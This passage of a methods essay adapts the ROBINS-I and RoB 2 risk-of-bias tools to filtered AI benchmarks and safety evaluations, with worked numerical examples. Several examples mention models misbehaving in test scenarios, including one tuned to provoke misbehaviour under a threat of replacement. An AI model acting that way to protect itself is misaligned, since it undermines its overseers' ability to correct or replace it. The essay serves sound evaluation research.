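The published counts are enough to show how severe the bias is. The new model got 120 of the 400 items right. Even if it got all 600 deleted items right, it would score 720 out of 1,000, against the old model's 600. Its lead on the full pool is at most 12 points, and it may well be behind. The reported lead of 30 points is therefore at least 18 points too large, which is the clear evidence that a "yes" to 3.8 requires. An assessor who insisted on a target trial of only the 400 items would still find the old model's zero misleading, but the counts wouldn't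 show by how much, so a serious rating would be easier to defend.

The team keeps the list of 400 items fixed and runs both models on it again. The old model scores 12% and the new one 30%, an 18-point lead. Because the filter run no longer counts towards the result, failing it becomes an eligibility criterion. The answer to question 3.3 is "no", and the risk of selection bias is rated low.

That rating applies only to the claim that the new model is 18 points better on these 400 items. The earlier count shows that its lead across the pool can't be more than about 12 points. If the paper says the new model is 18 points better at exams, that claim is wrong even though the result has a low risk of selection bias.

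A team runs three models on a pool of items. The first gets 70% right, and the second and third get 60% each. The team then compares the first two on only the items that the third failed. If both models' results correlate at 0.5 with the third model's, the first will score about 42% and the second about 30%. Both scores are far below the models' scores on the full pool, but the first model's lead only grows from 10 points to 12, which is hardly a material change.

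Suppose the third model is a close relative of the second, and their results correlate at 0.7. The second model's score drops to 18%, and the lead grows to 24 points. The answer to 3.4 becomes "probably yes". The rating becomes serious, with the bias favouring the first model, unless the team corrected for the overlap or showed that it was harmless. The assessor can't distinguish these two situations by the scores alone, and so has to find out how the models are related.

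**A mitigation on pruned scenarios.** As in the earlier example, the team keeps 12 of 100 scenarios after a pilot, uses the pilot's 39% as its baseline, and reports a fall to 30% with the mitigation.

The pilot ran only the untreated model, and the team selected scenarios based on that model's misbehaviour, so the answers to 3.3, 3.4 and 3.5 are all "yes". Regression to the mean could explain the whole fall, as it did in that example, but the published figures don't show whether it does, so the answer to 3.8 should be "probably no". If someone reran the untreated model on the 12 scenarios and got 30%, that would be clear evidence of severe bias, but the rerun would also provide a better result to assess.

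A much larger fall would be more convincing. If the rate with the mitigation were 2%, a scenario with that true rate would have less than one chance in 1,000 of passing the pilot. Luck couldn't explain how 12 out of 100 passed, so the mitigation would have to have had some effect. The rating could still be serious, because it concerns the size of the effect as well as its existence.

### When the fault lies in what the team reported

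ROBINS-I has a separate domain for selection of the reported result, Domain 6 in the 2025 form. In their handbook chapter, Sterne and colleagues describe researchers choosing among several measurements of an outcome, several analyses, or several subgroups of participants because one gave a more interesting result.

The subgroup case looks a lot like filtering. A good way to tell them apart is to find out what the team looked at when it chose. The problem belongs in Domain 3 if the team looked at one model's answers, and in Domain 6 if it looked at the gap between models or the apparent effect of a mitigation.

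Suppose a team tests a useless safeguard on 40 scenarios, running each scenario ten times with the safeguard and ten times without it. The true misbehaviour rate is 30% throughout. If the team reports only the ten scenarios in which the safeguard seemed to work best, misbehaviour will appear to fall by about 25 percentage points. The comparison included all 40 scenarios and the full results exist, but the team used those results to choose which scenarios to report.

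The first study of emergent misalignment is a milder example, because the researchers picked its eight main questions for the interesting behaviour they elicited. Qi and colleagues chose their main comparison late, which is the same problem with analyses instead of subgroups.

Neither domain covers unpublished evaluations. If a developer runs five safety tests and publishes only three, the missing two may bias an overall assessment, but Sterne and colleagues leave missing results outside ROBINS-I.

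### Where the tool fits badly

The most serious weakness is that the rating depends on when the filter ran. Many benchmarks were filtered by other people years before the study under assessment. In those cases ROBINS-I treats the filter as an eligibility criterion, so the comparison can get a low risk-of-bias rating even when the filter has plainly affected it.

In *Adversarial NLI*, for example, RoBERTa scored lower than BERT on questions that people had written to fool RoBERTa models, although it scored higher on ordinary ones. The RoBERTa being compared wasn't one of the filter models, so the answer to 3.3 is "no" and the rating is low.

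The earlier example compared a scenario tuned to produce misbehaviour under a threat of replacement with the same scenario without the threat. If both versions had fresh runs, this comparison would also get a low risk-of-bias rating under ROBINS-I. The gap is real for that wording, but the team wants to draw a conclusion about threats in general.

These are failures of representativeness, which isn't a ROBINS-I domain. The 2025 form classes differences between the target trial and the reviewer's wider question as generalisability, which Cochrane's handbook covers separately as "indirectness". It is clearer to keep the proposed rating and add a line such as "low risk for the 400 retained items; not evidence about the other 600". An assessor could instead override it and rate the result at serious risk of bias, but readers would then mistake a problem with the wider claim for a problem with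 the comparison.

Some other parts of the tool are easier to complete for benchmarks than for medical studies. Confounding is the main concern in most patient studies, because doctors give different drugs to different people. When both models answer the same items, differences between the items can't confound the comparison, although differences in settings still can, for instance if only one model had web search.

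### RoB 2 and exclusions after random assignment

If agent runs are expensive, a team might randomly assign each task to only one condition. RoB 2 is then a better tool than ROBINS-I. In *RoB 2*, Sterne, Savović and colleagues (2019) describe five domains, each rated low risk, some concerns or high risk. None is called selection bias, because they dropped that label after finding that people use the term inconsistently.

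Under RoB 2, researchers estimating the effect of assigning a treatment should analyse all randomised participants in their assigned groups. Higgins and colleagues rank an analysis that leaves out only participants with missing outcomes as second best, and place one that excludes eligible participants in the lowest group.

Suppose a team randomly assigns 200 tasks, 100 to run with a safeguard and 100 without. The model misbehaves on 40 tasks without the safeguard and on 20 with it. The safeguard also makes the model refuse another 30 tasks, which the team drops as incomplete. The misbehavior rate with the safeguard becomes 20 out of 70, or 29%, so the reported reduction is 11 percentage points instead of 20. The exclusion makes the safeguard look less effective than it is, so filtering does not always make a new method look better.

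A refusal is a recorded outcome because it shows that the model did not misbehave. Dropping refusals is therefore an analysis error, which RoB 2 covers under deviations from the intended treatment. If a crash had destroyed the outputs before anyone could score them, RoB 2 would cover the loss under missing outcome data. In ROBINS-I, dropping the refusals would lead to "yes" for questions 3.3, 3.4 and 3.5. If the team had pruned its tasks before assigning them, RoB 2 would treat the pruning as part of the trial's eligibility criteria, so it also would not assess whether the remaining tasks were representative.

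Both tools let the assessor predict the direction of the bias. In the RoB 2 paper, Sterne and colleagues advise against guessing the direction without a clear rationale. The assessor of a filtered study often has one, because they know which model's successes the team removed. If the filter used a mixed panel or is undocumented, it is better to leave the direction blank.

### How well reviewers use ROBINS-I

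Iheozor-Ejiofor, Savović and colleagues (2025), in *The application of ROBINS-I guidance in systematic reviews of non-randomised studies*, examined 492 medical reviews from the second half of 2022. Only one met all ten of their criteria for using and reporting ROBINS-I. Five (1%) reported specifying a target trial. Of the 476 that gave any ROBINS-I results, 11% justified their ratings and 3% published their answers to the signalling questions.

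Only 12% of those 476 reviews tied their ratings to particular outcomes or results. Many rated whole studies instead, which defeats much of the tool's purpose.

These figures cover only what the reviews reported. Iheozor-Ejiofor and colleagues didn't contact the reviewers, some of whom may have specified a target trial without writing it down. Failing one of the ten criteria can also be a minor fault, such as calling a rating "high" instead of "serious". But readers need the answers and reasons behind a rating to tell whether it was made carefully.

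Reviewers also disagree with each other. *Real‐world evaluation of interconsensus agreement of risk of bias tools* compared the ratings that different Cochrane reviews gave the same studies and found considerable variability, both within domains and overall. Two reviewers had probably agreed on each rating, which should have made the ratings more consistent than individual ones. An earlier study by Jeyaraman and colleagues found that agreement ranged from poor to substantial, depending on the domain.

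The reviews that Iheozor-Ejiofor and colleagues examined predate Version 2. Cochrane says the new version should make assessments more reliable. It can't if two assessors start with different target trials, which is an easy mistake to make with filtered benchmarks.

There seems to be no published adaptation of ROBINS-I to machine-learning evaluations, and no one has tested whether assessors agree when they use the rewording given here. Two people should therefore answer the questions separately for any result that matters and publish their answers alongside the rating. If they disagree about 3.3 or 3.4, the cause will often be a missing fact, such as whether the team reran the old model, and the benchmark's builders may be able to supply it.
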